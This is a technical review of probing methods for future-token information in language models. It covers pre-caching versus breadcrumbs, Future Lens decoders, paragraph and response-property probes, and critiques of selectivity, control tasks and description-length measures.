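When researchers measure performance by log loss, conditional probing estimates a quantity called conditional V-information:

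I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

V is a family of probes, such as all linear ones, and Y is the target. H_V(Y | B) is the lowest average value of −log p(Y) that any probe in the family can reach when it receives B. The difference is how much this value falls when probes also receive h.

Ordinary mutual information is no use when the baseline is the whole prefix, because the prefix fully determines the hidden state. Once the prefix is known, the state adds zero information about any future token. V-information can still be positive because it allows only the calculations that a given family of probes can perform. Hewitt and colleagues compare an encrypted document with its decrypted version. Both contain the same information about the topic, but only the decrypted version is much use to a reader without the key.

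A positive gain over the prefix therefore means that the model has computed something the probe could not, though not necessarily a prediction of the future token. A linear probe on the separate embeddings of "Madison", "Square" and "Garden" can only add up a contribution from each word. A state that identifies the arena would improve on this baseline even if the model had not yet predicted "York". A baseline that can combine words, such as an embedding of the whole phrase, would remove some of this advantage.

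Conditional probing could also extend Jung and colleagues' comparison. They trained their text predictors and hidden-state probes separately, so the hidden states may contain useful information about later events that the text embeddings lack, even if the probes don't score higher overall.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite Kunz and Kuhlmann's objection as one reason to measure the mutual information between compressed hidden states instead of using probes. This removes the risk that a probe learns the task, but the states at two positions may still share information only because both draw on the same earlier words.

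### A task the probe cannot solve by itself

Wu and colleagues avoided the need for a text baseline by choosing a target that a linear probe could not calculate from the input. Their small transformers received two numbers at each step n: x_n, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and z_n, which was 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The correct output was

y_n = z_n [sin(10x_{n−1}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10})] + (1 − z_n) x_n

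When z_n is 0, the model only has to repeat x_n. When z_n is 1, it needs the sines for the previous ten numbers. The sine of 10x_n is never useful at step n, but it may be needed at any of the next ten steps.

A linear probe cannot get this sine from x_n because the two are almost uncorrelated. As x grows by 1, sin(10x) goes through about one and a half full cycles, so its positive and negative values cancel out. For a standard normal x,

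E[x sin(10x)] = 10 E[cos(10x)] = 10e^(−50)

Dividing by the standard deviation of the sine, about 0.71, gives a correlation of roughly 3 × 10⁻²¹. The other inputs are independent of x_n, so they don't help either. This argument applies only to linear probes, because an MLP probe could approximate the sine.

Wu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the states of two-layer models:

- **Before the first layer**, the state at step n was correlated only with x_n.
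- **After the first layer**, it was correlated with sin(10x_n), but not with the sine for any earlier number.
- **After the second layer**, it was also correlated with the sines for the previous ten numbers.

This is the pattern to expect if the first layer computes each sine in advance and the second adds up the ten it needs. The probe's failure before the first layer also confirms that the probe was not doing the calculation itself.

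To test whether the models benefited from this preparation, Wu and colleagues compared ordinary training with myopic training. In ordinary training, an error at a later position also changes how the model processes earlier positions. With myopic training, the model can still read its earlier states, but later errors don't adjust those states to make them more useful.

They measured the models' errors with Huber loss, which penalises large errors less heavily than squared error does, and divided it by p:

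| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always output zero would score 1.26, so the myopic models learned very little. Without stored sines, a model has to calculate all ten in its second layer. The ordinary models calculated the sines in advance even when p was 0.01, which gives a 90 per cent chance that a given sine will never be needed.

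### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs in natural language

The sine task is a clear case of pre-caching, because the sines are useless for the model's current output. Wu and colleagues measure pre-caching by the myopia gap, which is how much worse a model does after myopic training. The gap should be small if breadcrumbs are enough, that is, if features useful for the current token also serve later ones.

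They trained models with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter design on passages of 64 tokens. Loss was the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The ordinary model had a loss of 3.28, the myopic model 3.40, and a third model, which could not use any earlier token, 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context, although its training never rewarded it for preparing that context.

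Preparing for later tokens also seemed to make the ordinary model only slightly worse at predicting the next one. Wu and colleagues trained another model that took its past states from the frozen ordinary model, so all of its own computation could go toward predicting the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models do.

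In the Pythia family, the gap grew as model size increased from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models. For these tests, however, they took models that had already had ordinary training and trained them further on 10 million short passages, so part of the gap could reflect how well each model adapted to the new training method.

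Rofin and colleagues later trained very small models on simple children's stories and found a much larger gap, with losses of 2.53 for ordinary training and 3.29 for myopic training. Their texts, models and method all differed from those of Wu and colleagues. In particular, they stopped the weights that read earlier states from learning from later errors, which Wu and colleagues had allowed, and this may have handicapped their myopic models further. Probes decoded parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well after either kind of training, so these models did not need pre-caching to learn simple syntax.

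Rofin and colleagues identified another reason a state may contain information that doesn't help predict the next token, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at one position can also appear at positions where it doesn't help. In a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, probes could recover the contents of squares that had no effect on the next legal move, though less accurately than those of squares that did. Both pre-caching and circuit sharing had contributed to the model's representation of the squares that had no effect.

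Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested whether predicting the next token and preparing for later ones compete. They added an extra step after every input token, where the model made its prediction, and kept the state from the input token for long-term use. This lowered the loss at every model size they tried, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and 0.068 at 1.7 billion.

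Some of this improvement came from the additional computation. Monea and colleagues also trained a version that used the same extra step for both jobs, and separating the jobs lowered the loss by about another 0.02 at every model size. The two jobs therefore seem to compete, but only slightly, and the competition did not grow with scale in these experiments. The overall gain grew with scale because of the extra step.

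Rofin and colleagues' experiment on Gemma 2 2B is the most direct test of whether pre-caching explains future-token decoding. They used a sparse autoencoder to break hidden states down into many separate features, then removed each feature in turn and compared the effect on the next-token prediction with the effect on later predictions. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens further ahead and measured how closely each feature lined up with the directions those maps used most.

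Features with relatively large effects on later predictions aligned less with the maps at every distance tested. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence that linear future-token decoders in this model rely mainly on features that serve the next token, but weaker evidence that the model does little pre-caching, because a pre-cached feature need not correspond to any particular token. Many of the features with the largest relative effects on later predictions concerned computer code or the formal structure of a text. For instance, a feature that records an open bracket could affect many later predictions without helping a probe identify the token three places ahead.

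## What have studies that decode future text found, and with which controls?

Researchers have decoded several kinds of future text from hidden states, from the token after next to the subject of a coming paragraph. Their decoders usually do much better than chance. But these studies rarely include random-label controls, and most of their baselines use less of the earlier text than a hidden state can encode. It is therefore unclear how much of the prediction the model had already computed and how much the decoder computed.

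### The next few tokens

Pal and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of this kind, on GPT-J-6B. They compared four ways to decode later tokens from a single hidden state:

1. A linear probe directly scores every token in GPT-J's vocabulary.
2. A linear map predicts GPT-J's last-layer state at a later position, which GPT-J's own output step then decodes.
3. With a fixed prompt, the researchers run GPT-J on unrelated text, such as "The multi-tokens present here are". At one layer, they replace the state of the last token with the state they want to decode, then check how GPT-J continues.
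4. With a learned prompt, they do the same, but use ten trained vectors in place of the unrelated words. They train a separate set of vectors for each layer.

The third and fourth decoders succeed on the state for "in" from the Madison Square Garden example if GPT-J continues the other prompt with "New York City".

Pal and colleagues trained the linear decoders on 100,000 positions in the Pile and the learned prompts on 10,000 of these. They tested all four decoders on another 1,000 positions. The learned prompt did best at layer 14, halfway through the model. The accuracies below are for that layer, calculated from the paper's separate results for short and long tokens:

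| Decoder | What it receives | Accuracy at offset 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Hidden state | 25 |
| Linear map to a later state | Hidden state | 25 |
| Fixed prompt | Hidden state and true next token | 20 |
| Learned prompt | Hidden state and true next token | 49 |

A bigram baseline, which used counts of token pairs from 900,000 documents, scored 20.1 per cent. The learned prompt scored more than twice as high, while the linear decoders scored only about five percentage points higher than the baseline.

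The learned prompt also succeeded on text other than long names. Its accuracy on named entities was 44 per cent at offset 2, 42 per cent at offset 3 and 37 per cent at offset 4, which Pal and colleagues describe as similar to or slightly below its overall accuracy. They conclude that a single state encodes information about tokens beyond the next one.

However, the learned prompt has an advantage over the linear decoders. To test it at offset 2, Pal and colleagues add the true next token after the transplanted state, so GPT-J receives "New" before predicting "York". At offset 3, it receives "New York" before predicting "City". Part of the prompt's accuracy could therefore come from GPT-J's general ability to predict which tokens follow "New".

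A fair baseline would also receive these tokens. The paper does not specify whether the bigram model's input is the current token or the next one. Either way, it uses only counts of token pairs and is a much weaker predictor than GPT-J. A closer comparison would run GPT-J on a learned prompt and the true next token, without the transplanted state.

The experiment already comes close to including this baseline. In a transformer, a later position can read a transplanted state only in the layers above the transplant. That leaves 14 layers for a transplant at layer 14, one for a transplant at layer 27, and none at layer 28. The learned prompt's score at layer 28 therefore measures how well GPT-J predicts from the prompt and the true next token alone. Accuracy is higher in the middle layers, so the state must contribute something there.

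The same fact weakens another of the paper's conclusions. The learned prompt's accuracy at offset 2 peaks in the middle layers, and Pal and colleagues infer from this that those layers encode information about later tokens. But accuracy would fall towards the top of the model even if the upper layers held just as much of this information, because GPT-J has fewer layers left in which to use it.

Those remaining layers also make the learned prompt a powerful decoder. With a state from layer 14, half of GPT-J's layers can still combine "New" with whatever the state holds about Madison Square Garden, so the state does not have to contain "York". Pal and colleagues found that prompts trained for offset 2 also worked well at later offsets, which suggests that the prompts help GPT-J use the state as general context rather than read out a token stored for one particular position.

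Two further comparisons would help to measure what the state contributes. Researchers could transplant a state from a different text in which the next token is also "New". If GPT-J still predicts "York" as often, the next token explains the prediction. They could also leave out the state and give GPT-J the last few tokens of the original text, such as "located in New". The number of tokens GPT-J needs to predict as well as it does with the learned prompt would show how much context the state provides.

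Pal and colleagues also found that the learned prompt did better when the model was more confident about its next token:

| Model's confidence (%) | Learned prompt's accuracy at offset 2 (%) |
|---|---|
| 0–30 | 26 |
| 30–60 | 57 |
| 60–90 | 77 |
| 90–100 | 95 |

Future Lens suggests that users can generally trust the decoded tokens when the model is confident. That may be good practical advice, but it is not strong evidence of planning. GPT-J tends to be confident in predictable text, such as the middle of a stock phrase, where a baseline that uses only the text would also do well. Scoring the bigram model separately in each confidence group would show how much of the rise in accuracy with confidence comes from easier text.

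The whole test set is also more predictable than ordinary text, because it includes only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly. Testing every position would show how much this selection affects the results.

The paper reports no random-label control. The omission matters most for the linear probe, which has about 2,000 weights for each training example. Training the probe to predict one random target assigned to each current token would show how much it can memorise. Memorisation is less likely to explain the learned prompt's success, since each prompt has only 40,960 trained parameters, and it cannot explain the fixed prompt's results, because that decoder is not trained.

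The study therefore provides good evidence that a state from the middle of GPT-J holds a useful summary of the text so far, and some evidence that a linear decoder can extract more information from it than pair counts provide. It does not establish that GPT-J had already computed "York" when it was about to output "New".

Kim and Lee applied the second of these decoders to the state from which a model predicts "a" or "an", where looking ahead is useful because the choice depends on the word after the article. They decoded that word, which is at offset 2. In the late layers of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 3 1B, the correct word was among the decoder's five highest-scoring tokens at most about 90 per cent of the time.

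Accuracy was much lower in a control that used randomly chosen tokens in place of articles. This control tests whether later words are easier to decode where predicting the article depends on them. It does not measure memorisation, because it keeps the real labels and changes the positions. Kim and Lee kept only examples in which the model correctly predicted both the article and the word after it, and they applied the same filter to the control. The words that follow articles might still be easier to guess from context, and running a text-only predictor at both sets of positions could check this.

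Ma and Rui used probes on general text as a negative control for their rhyme experiments, because they expected little planning in general text. At offset 8, these probes did no better than predictions from token frequencies.

### Properties of a whole response

Dong and colleagues asked whether the hidden states at the end of a prompt predict features of the whole response. Their main experiments used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The models wrote their responses by greedy decoding, and MLP probes with one hidden layer predicted six properties:

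| Property of the response | Prompt | What in the prompt could help to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | A general question or instruction | How broad the question is |
| Number of reasoning steps | A maths problem | The length and difficulty of the problem |
| Which of four animals appears | The first sentence of a story | The setting and characters |
| Which of five answers the model chooses | A common-sense question with options | The question and options |
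| Whether the chosen answer is correct | A medical or science question | The subject and difficulty |
| Whether the model judges a claim correctly | A true or false statement | The topic and wording |

For the first two properties, the probes predicted numbers that correlated with the true values, more strongly in the models trained to follow instructions. For the other four, the probes beat random guessing, which would be right 25 per cent of the time for animals, 20 per cent for the choice of answer and 50 per cent for each of the two measures of correctness.

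Small probes were enough, with performance levelling off at about 16 hidden units for the two numbers, 32 for the animals and answers, and 8 for the measures of correctness. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that the patterns are prominent in the hidden states. The probes' small size also makes memorisation less likely, though the researchers did not run a random-label control to test for it.

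The more serious problem is that the prompt's text might predict the same properties. A request to explain why oceans matter is likely to get a longer answer than a request for a date. A story that begins on a farm makes some animals more likely than others. Dong and colleagues did not train a predictor on the text alone, so their comparison with random guessing does not show how much the hidden states add beyond the text.

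They did test probes across datasets, for example by training on one collection of maths problems and testing on another. The probes still beat the baselines, although less clearly. This makes it less likely that the probes relied on quirks of one dataset, but many cues in the text would also carry over. For example, a long problem with many quantities probably needs more steps in either collection.

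Dong and colleagues also compared the probes with the models' own estimates, asking each model in a separate run how long its response would be or which animal it would choose. Base models did about as well as random guessing or worse, and the other models were only slightly better. Dong and colleagues infer that models encode more about their plans than they can explicitly access. But a model may be bad at answering such questions for many reasons, so beating its estimates is not evidence that the probes outperform a good text predictor.

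The study tried to rule out one simple cue, the first token of the response. If a model receives a yes-or-no question in English or French, a probe could distinguish "yes" or "no" from "oui" or "non" just by detecting the language. The researchers therefore asked for an explanation before the final answer in the multiple-choice tasks, and they excluded stories that mentioned an animal in the first two words. These precautions stop the first token from being the target, but it may still help a probe predict the target. A baseline that receives only the model's probabilities for the first token would measure how much it helps.

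The researchers enlarged their datasets by cutting responses off several tokens before the revealing word and adding hidden states from those points. By then, the response may already have given the answer away. In one example, the model writes that a character who wants company "would go to a populated area" before it selects the option "populated areas". It is unclear how many test examples came from partway through a response, but a text baseline would have to receive the same partial responses.

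Dong and colleagues found that their probes' accuracy was high at the start of responses, lower in the middle and high again near the end. They suggest that a model first forms a global plan, then focuses on local wording, and finally has enough context to make the target clear. A predictor that only gathered clues from the text should not get worse as it reads more. However, accuracy could also dip because the model stores the same information differently in the middle of a response, in a form that a probe trained mostly on other positions cannot read.

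To separate a model's own plan from cues in the prompt, researchers could train one probe on Llama's states to predict Llama's choice of animal, and another on the same states to predict Mistral's choice for the same prompts. If both probes did equally well, the states would probably encode something about the prompt that influences any model. If the first probe did better on prompts where the two models chose differently, that would be evidence that the states encode information specific to Llama's response.

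### Coming paragraphs

Pochinkov and colleagues decoded whole paragraphs from Llama 3.2 3B's activations at the line break before each paragraph, and compared two decoders.

The first is a linear map into the vector space of SONAR, a separate model that converts text into a vector of 1,024 numbers and back. The map takes the outputs of 24 components in the language model's last 12 layers. The researchers trained it on 100,000 examples to predict the SONAR vector of the coming paragraph, then used SONAR to turn the prediction into text.

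The second decoder needs no training. It runs Llama on a prompt that contains only a line break, replaces the line break's states at every layer with those from the original text, and generates up to 128 tokens.

To score the results, the researchers used a text-embedding model to measure the similarity between each decoded paragraph and the original. Their baselines included a blank prompt and a blank prompt followed by the first few tokens of the real paragraph:

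| Source of the paragraph | Average similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Transplanted states | 0.43 |
| Blank prompt and first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map to SONAR | 0.55 |
| Full earlier text, written again | 0.82 |
| Original, converted to SONAR and back | 0.94 |

The paper concludes that the activations are about as useful for decoding the future paragraph as five of its tokens. Its baseline measures how well a model can continue from a few true tokens without the original state, which addresses a weakness in the study by Pal and colleagues.

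The linear map recovered the subject of the original paragraph more often than the transplanted states did, but recovered its details less often. A language model rated 76 per cent of paragraphs from the linear map as at least related in subject to the original, compared with 43 per cent from the transplanted states, 51 per cent when Llama received the first ten tokens and 4 per cent when it received a blank prompt. Only 3 per cent of paragraphs from the linear map shared details, including some supporting facts, with the original, compared with 15 per cent from the transplanted states and 17 per cent when Llama received the first five tokens.

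The subject is also the easiest part to infer from earlier text. To create their dataset, Pochinkov and colleagues gave Llama prompts that specified a type of document, a title, a vague list of topics and a length. A decoder could get the subject right by recovering the title. In one example, the original paragraph is about understanding migraine triggers, and the linear map produces a repetitive paragraph about understanding and preventing migraine symptoms. The decoded paragraph fits the document but contains little specific to the original paragraph.

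The baselines do not address this possibility because neither includes the original prompt or the preceding paragraphs. The blank prompt contains no information about the document, and the first five tokens of a paragraph may not reveal its subject. A fairer baseline would be a linear map trained to predict the coming paragraph's SONAR vector from a vector of the earlier text.

Researchers could also compare the decoded text with other paragraphs from the same document. If it resembles the next paragraph no more than the one after that, the decoder has probably recovered only the document's general subject. As a control task, they could shuffle the target paragraphs within each document, which would preserve the subject but break the link between each line break and the paragraph that follows it.

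Probe capacity seems to be less of a concern, even though the linear map has about 75 million weights. Pochinkov and colleagues also trained an MLP with 8,192 hidden units, and it did no better than the linear map, with an average similarity of 0.50 compared with 0.51. Both scores use a different embedding model from the scores in the table, so they are not comparable with those.

The study's experiments with sudden changes of subject reveal more about what information from the context a state contains. In one, the researchers prompted the model for a paragraph on cleaning a house, followed by one on either kidney disease or monster trucks. When they mixed states from the two versions, layers about 60 to 80 per cent of the way through the model had the most influence on the subject of the next paragraph.

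In another experiment, on Gemma 2 9B, they decoded states at tokens near the change of subject. Averaged over 20 pairs of subjects, the similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the line break, 0.48 at it and 0.65 after it. So the state at the line break favours the subject the model is about to write about, rather than preserving the document's subjects equally.

Pochinkov and colleagues take the low scores before the line break as moderate evidence that the model does not plan the second paragraph in advance. However, a model that receives a state from the middle of the first paragraph will normally continue that paragraph, so it could hold information about the second paragraph's subject without writing about it within 128 tokens.

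They also tried to decode an outline of the document from the state after the prompt. Only 54 per cent of the decoded outlines were at least on a related subject, and only 24 per cent shared at least minimal details with the real outline. Since the prompts already named the topics, these weak results probably reflect the decoder's limitations as well as any lack of planning by the model.

### Comparisons that hold the text constant

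The prompts in these last two studies differ in ways that help to predict the responses. Jung and colleagues removed this source of information by using the same instruction, "Write a long story", for every story and relying on sampling to make the stories different. A probe could still use the story written so far to predict the next event, so the comparison with text-only predictors was still necessary.

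*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, which complete tasks over many turns. Linear probes use a model's internal state after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns to predict whether the run will succeed. The study measures how well the probes rank runs of the same task, so a probe can't score well just by detecting task difficulty. It also compares the probes with a baseline that uses only the length of the run so far, and checks the method with random noise, shuffled labels and a feature that contains the outcome.

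Researchers could test Dong and colleagues' measures of correctness in this way, but only after the model has started its response. At the end of the prompt, the hidden state is the same in every run, so no probe could predict which runs will succeed.

*LightMTP* instead compares models while holding the text constant. It trained language models with about 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, some to predict only the next token and others to prepare for several tokens, and then trained linear probes on each model's last hidden state. All the probes used the same training and test positions, taken from text that none of the models had seen.

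The positions and targets were identical, so neither label frequencies nor easier text can explain a difference between two models. Training models to predict several tokens generally made tokens at offset 2 and beyond easier to decode, but often somewhat reduced accuracy on the next token. This is good evidence that training can increase the information about later tokens that a linear probe can extract. It is still unclear whether the extra information consists of predictions or better-preserved context.

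One of the models is especially useful as a reference because its training directly rewarded making the next four tokens linearly decodable. During training, it had a separate linear output layer for each of those tokens, with the same form as a linear probe, and all four layers read the same last hidden state. It had the highest probe accuracy of all the models at offsets 2 to 5. From offset 12 onwards, it had lower probe accuracy than the model trained only on the next token, even though it was trained on about 21 per cent more text.

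A comparison like this shows how a probe scores when the model is known to have learned to prepare for later tokens. A random-label control would complement it by measuring how much the probe can memorise.

The main studies of future text, with the controls that would most help to interpret each one, are:

| Study | Target | Decoder | Baselines used | Controls missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | Tokens at offsets 1 to 4 | Linear maps, fixed prompts and learned prompts | Bigram counts | Learned prompt with the true next tokens but no state; random targets for the linear probe |
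| Kim and Lee | Word after "a" or "an" | Linear map and the model's output step | Randomly chosen positions | Text-only predictor at the same positions |
| Ma and Rui | Later tokens in general text | Linear probe | Token frequencies | Current-token baseline |
| *LightMTP* | Tokens at offsets 1 to 20 | Linear probe | Model trained only on the next token | Text-only predictor; random targets |
| Dong and colleagues | Six properties of a response | MLP probe | Random guessing; the model's own estimates | Text-only predictor; first-token baseline; another model's responses as targets |
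| Pochinkov and colleagues | Next paragraph or document outline | Linear map to SONAR; transplanted states | Blank prompt; first few tokens of the paragraph | Predictor that reads the earlier text; paragraphs shuffled within a document |
| Jung and colleagues | Types of coming story events | Linear probe | Constant guess; embeddings of the story so far | Text embeddings combined with hidden states; random labels |

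## What are the weaknesses of selectivity as a measure?

Critics have questioned both accuracies used to calculate selectivity. Some argue that researchers should use the best probe available, however much it can memorise, while others argue that accuracy on random labels does not measure the probe alone. Subtracting one accuracy from the other also does not show how hard each task was to learn, and small test sets can make the result very uncertain.

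### Should the probe be as good as possible?

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, even if it is complex. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the hidden state h reduces uncertainty about a label Y:

I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the state, and H(Y | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Researchers cannot calculate H(Y | h) directly, but a probe gives an upper limit. The probe's log loss, in bits, is

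loss = H(Y | h) + KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. A better probe has a smaller KL divergence, so H(Y) minus the probe's loss is a closer estimate of the mutual information. On this view, a weak probe gives a worse estimate, and there is no real difference between a state encoding a label and a probe learning the task.

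The data-processing inequality then leads to an awkward result. It states that applying a function c to the state cannot add information about the label:

I(Y; h) ≥ I(Y; c(h))

A hidden state h is a function of the text x, so I(Y; x) ≥ I(Y; h), where Y is a future token. If no two texts produce the same state, the text is also a function of the state, which gives I(Y; h) ≥ I(Y; x) and makes the two quantities equal. Every layer then holds as much information about the future token as the text does, so an unlimited probe would succeed on any layer. Pimentel and colleagues accept that we would learn about language from perfect probes, but nothing about the model.

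In place of control tasks, they propose control functions, which keep the real labels and change the probe's input. Their control functions replace each word's state with a vector that depends only on the word, such as one from fastText, a method that gives every word a single fixed vector. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

gain = I(Y; h) − I(Y; c(h))

Researchers estimate the gain by training one probe on each kind of input and comparing their losses. For future tokens, this means comparing a probe on the hidden state with a probe on the current token's input embedding. Conditional probing serves a similar purpose, but gives both probes the baseline vector.

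Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for part-of-speech tags in 11 languages, using a multilingual version of BERT. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes with different settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. BERT's vectors beat fastText's in only five of the languages. The gain was 0.16 bits in English, out of 3.61 bits of uncertainty about the tag, and −0.13 bits in Turkish.

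The data-processing inequality rules out a negative gain, so the negative result for Turkish must be an estimation error. The probe on BERT's vectors fell further short of a perfect probe than the probe on fastText's vectors did. Even with the best of 50 probes, the estimate therefore depended on how hard the information was to extract, as well as how much there was.

The main reply to the objection is that probing can measure ease of extraction, or how readily a limited predictor can use what is in the state. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible interpretation of Hewitt and Liang's work and call for a rigorous definition of it. Ease of extraction is the more useful quantity for studying look-ahead because the text already determines or suggests the future token, and researchers want to know how much of the work of predicting it the model has done.

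Selectivity is at best a rough guide to ease of extraction. Pimentel and colleagues question penalising memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising many words. One answer is that researchers want to know what the model has memorised, not what the probe has. But a linear probe for future tokens must learn separate weights for tens of thousands of tokens, even if the model has clearly encoded its prediction. A limit strict enough to stop the probe from memorising random targets could also stop it from reading that prediction.

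### Are control tasks and control functions equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between what a state encodes and what a probe learns. Combining the two equations for mutual information and loss gives

loss = H(Y) − I(Y; h) + KL

A probe can have a low loss because the state is informative or because the probe has learned the task well and so has a small KL divergence.

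They also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent when researchers measure both in log loss. If C is the control label, the control loss minus the real loss is

[H(C) − H(Y)] − I(C; h) + I(Y; h) + [KL_C − KL_Y]

Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the control labels are independent of the states, so I(C; h) is zero. If the label frequencies also match, the first bracket disappears. This leaves I(Y; h) plus the difference between the two KL terms. The error in a control function's estimate has the same form.

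The independence assumption is right for fully shuffled targets but wrong for Hewitt and Liang's control task. Their control label is a fixed function of the word, so a state that identifies the word also determines the label. If the labels had been independent of the states, their probes could not have scored between 71 and 93 per cent on them. When the states identify every word, I(C; h) equals H(C), and the difference for perfect probes becomes

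I(Y; h) − H(Y) = −H(Y | h)

This is never positive, while the true gain over a control function is never negative.

The same disagreement can appear when probes are scored by accuracy. In the earlier example with current tokens A and B, selectivity was −15 with a control task that gave each current token one random target. A control function that kept only the current token would give a difference of +9 (85 per cent minus 76).

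Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments do not show close agreement either. They trained part-of-speech probes with over 10,000 combinations of settings in English, French and Spanish, then compared how the two criteria ranked the settings. The rank correlations were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Zhu and Rudzicz describe this as high agreement because the correlations between the accuracy and log-loss versions of a single criterion were similar, at 0.06 to 0.18. But those correlations are also very low, which suggests that switching from accuracy to log loss alone can change which probe looks best.

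For future tokens, it is safer to treat control tasks and control functions as separate tests, although Belinkov's survey repeats the conclusion that the two criteria are almost equivalent. A control task that assigns a random target to each current token measures how much the probe can memorise, while a control function measures how much the state adds to what the probe can predict from the current token alone.

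### Does control accuracy measure the probe alone?

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe can learn a control task. If so, control accuracy should not depend on the model, and Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared a linear probe, an MLP probe and a prompting method on part-of-speech tagging in the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters). In the prompting method, they gave GPT-2 200 trained vectors, then the sentence, then the word to label, and read the tag from the model's next-token prediction.

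They then reset all of GPT-2's weights to random values and repeated the experiment:

| Model | Method | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| Trained | MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| Trained | Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |
| Random | Prompting | 13.1 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| Random | MLP probe | 47.9 | 45.7 | 2.2 |
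| Random | Linear probe | 38.8 | 35.8 | 3.1 |

Control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. On the random model, it fell by 67 points for prompting, 24 for the MLP probe and 13 for the linear probe. A probe has to recognise the words to learn the control labels, and the random model's states seem to make this harder.

Hewitt and Liang had found the reverse, with higher control accuracy on an untrained network than on ELMo's trained layers. The results probably differ because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above, whereas Li and colleagues randomised the whole model.

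These results are evidence against treating control accuracy as a fixed property of a probe, but they fit Hewitt and Liang's broader view that a score depends on both the probe and the representation. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their materials as well as their skill.

Li and colleagues conclude that prompting learns less by itself than the other probes do, because on the random model it barely beats always guessing the most common tag. But prompting works through GPT-2's own layers, so it may do badly on the random model only because random layers don't help it. On the trained model, prompting learned more of the control task's random labels than either of the other probes did. The control task therefore detected an ability to memorise that the test on the random model had missed. Pal and colleagues' learned prompts, which decode future tokens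 through GPT-J's own layers, could have a similar ability.

Comparisons of selectivity between layers can be misleading because control accuracy depends on the representation. For example, the linear probe was more selective on ELMo's layer 2 only because its control accuracy was lower there.

The same thing could easily happen with future tokens. Feucht and colleagues found that the current token becomes harder to decode in the higher layers of Llama 2. If the control task assigns each current token one random target, control accuracy should fall in those layers too. Selectivity would then rise even if the probe's accuracy on real future tokens stayed the same. A researcher who plotted only selectivity might conclude that the model forms a plan in its upper layers. Plotting the real and control accuracies separately avoids this mistake.

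### How much effort did the probe need?

Two probes can reach the same accuracy after training on very different amounts of data. Voita and Titov proposed measuring description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A short description means the states and labels have a regular relationship that a probe can learn quickly.

In their online code, the sender and receiver agree in advance on a probe design, a training procedure and a random seed. The sender transmits a small first block of labels with a uniform code, which treats all K labels as equally likely and uses log₂ K bits per label. Both sides then train the same probe on that block. The sender uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block, so a label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Both sides retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until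 the receiver has the whole dataset.

If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} | their hidden states)

The sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1, and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples. Voita and Titov's first block held 0.1 per cent of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the total.

In this invented example, two tasks each have 100 examples and four possible labels. For simplicity, the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability:

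| Examples | Real task: probability | Real task: bits | Control task: probability | Control task: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.25 | 20.0 | 0.25 | 20.0 |
| 11–20 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.25 | 20.0 |
| 21–50 | 0.8 | 9.7 | 0.5 | 30.0 |
| 51–100 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 0.9 | 7.6 |
| Total | | 47.3 | | 77.6 |

The probe does equally well on both tasks by the end, so comparing final scores would show no difference. But the probe needed more examples to learn the control task, which makes that task's code much longer.

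Voita and Titov obtained these results for part-of-speech tags on ELMo, with selectivity calculated from the accuracies they report:

| Layer | Selectivity | Code for real tags (kilobits) | Code for control labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.6 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real tags, but the random labels needed a code about 1.7 times as long. A second method, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results. This method also removed unneeded units from the probe during training. At layer 1, the last two sets of units shrank to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random labels.

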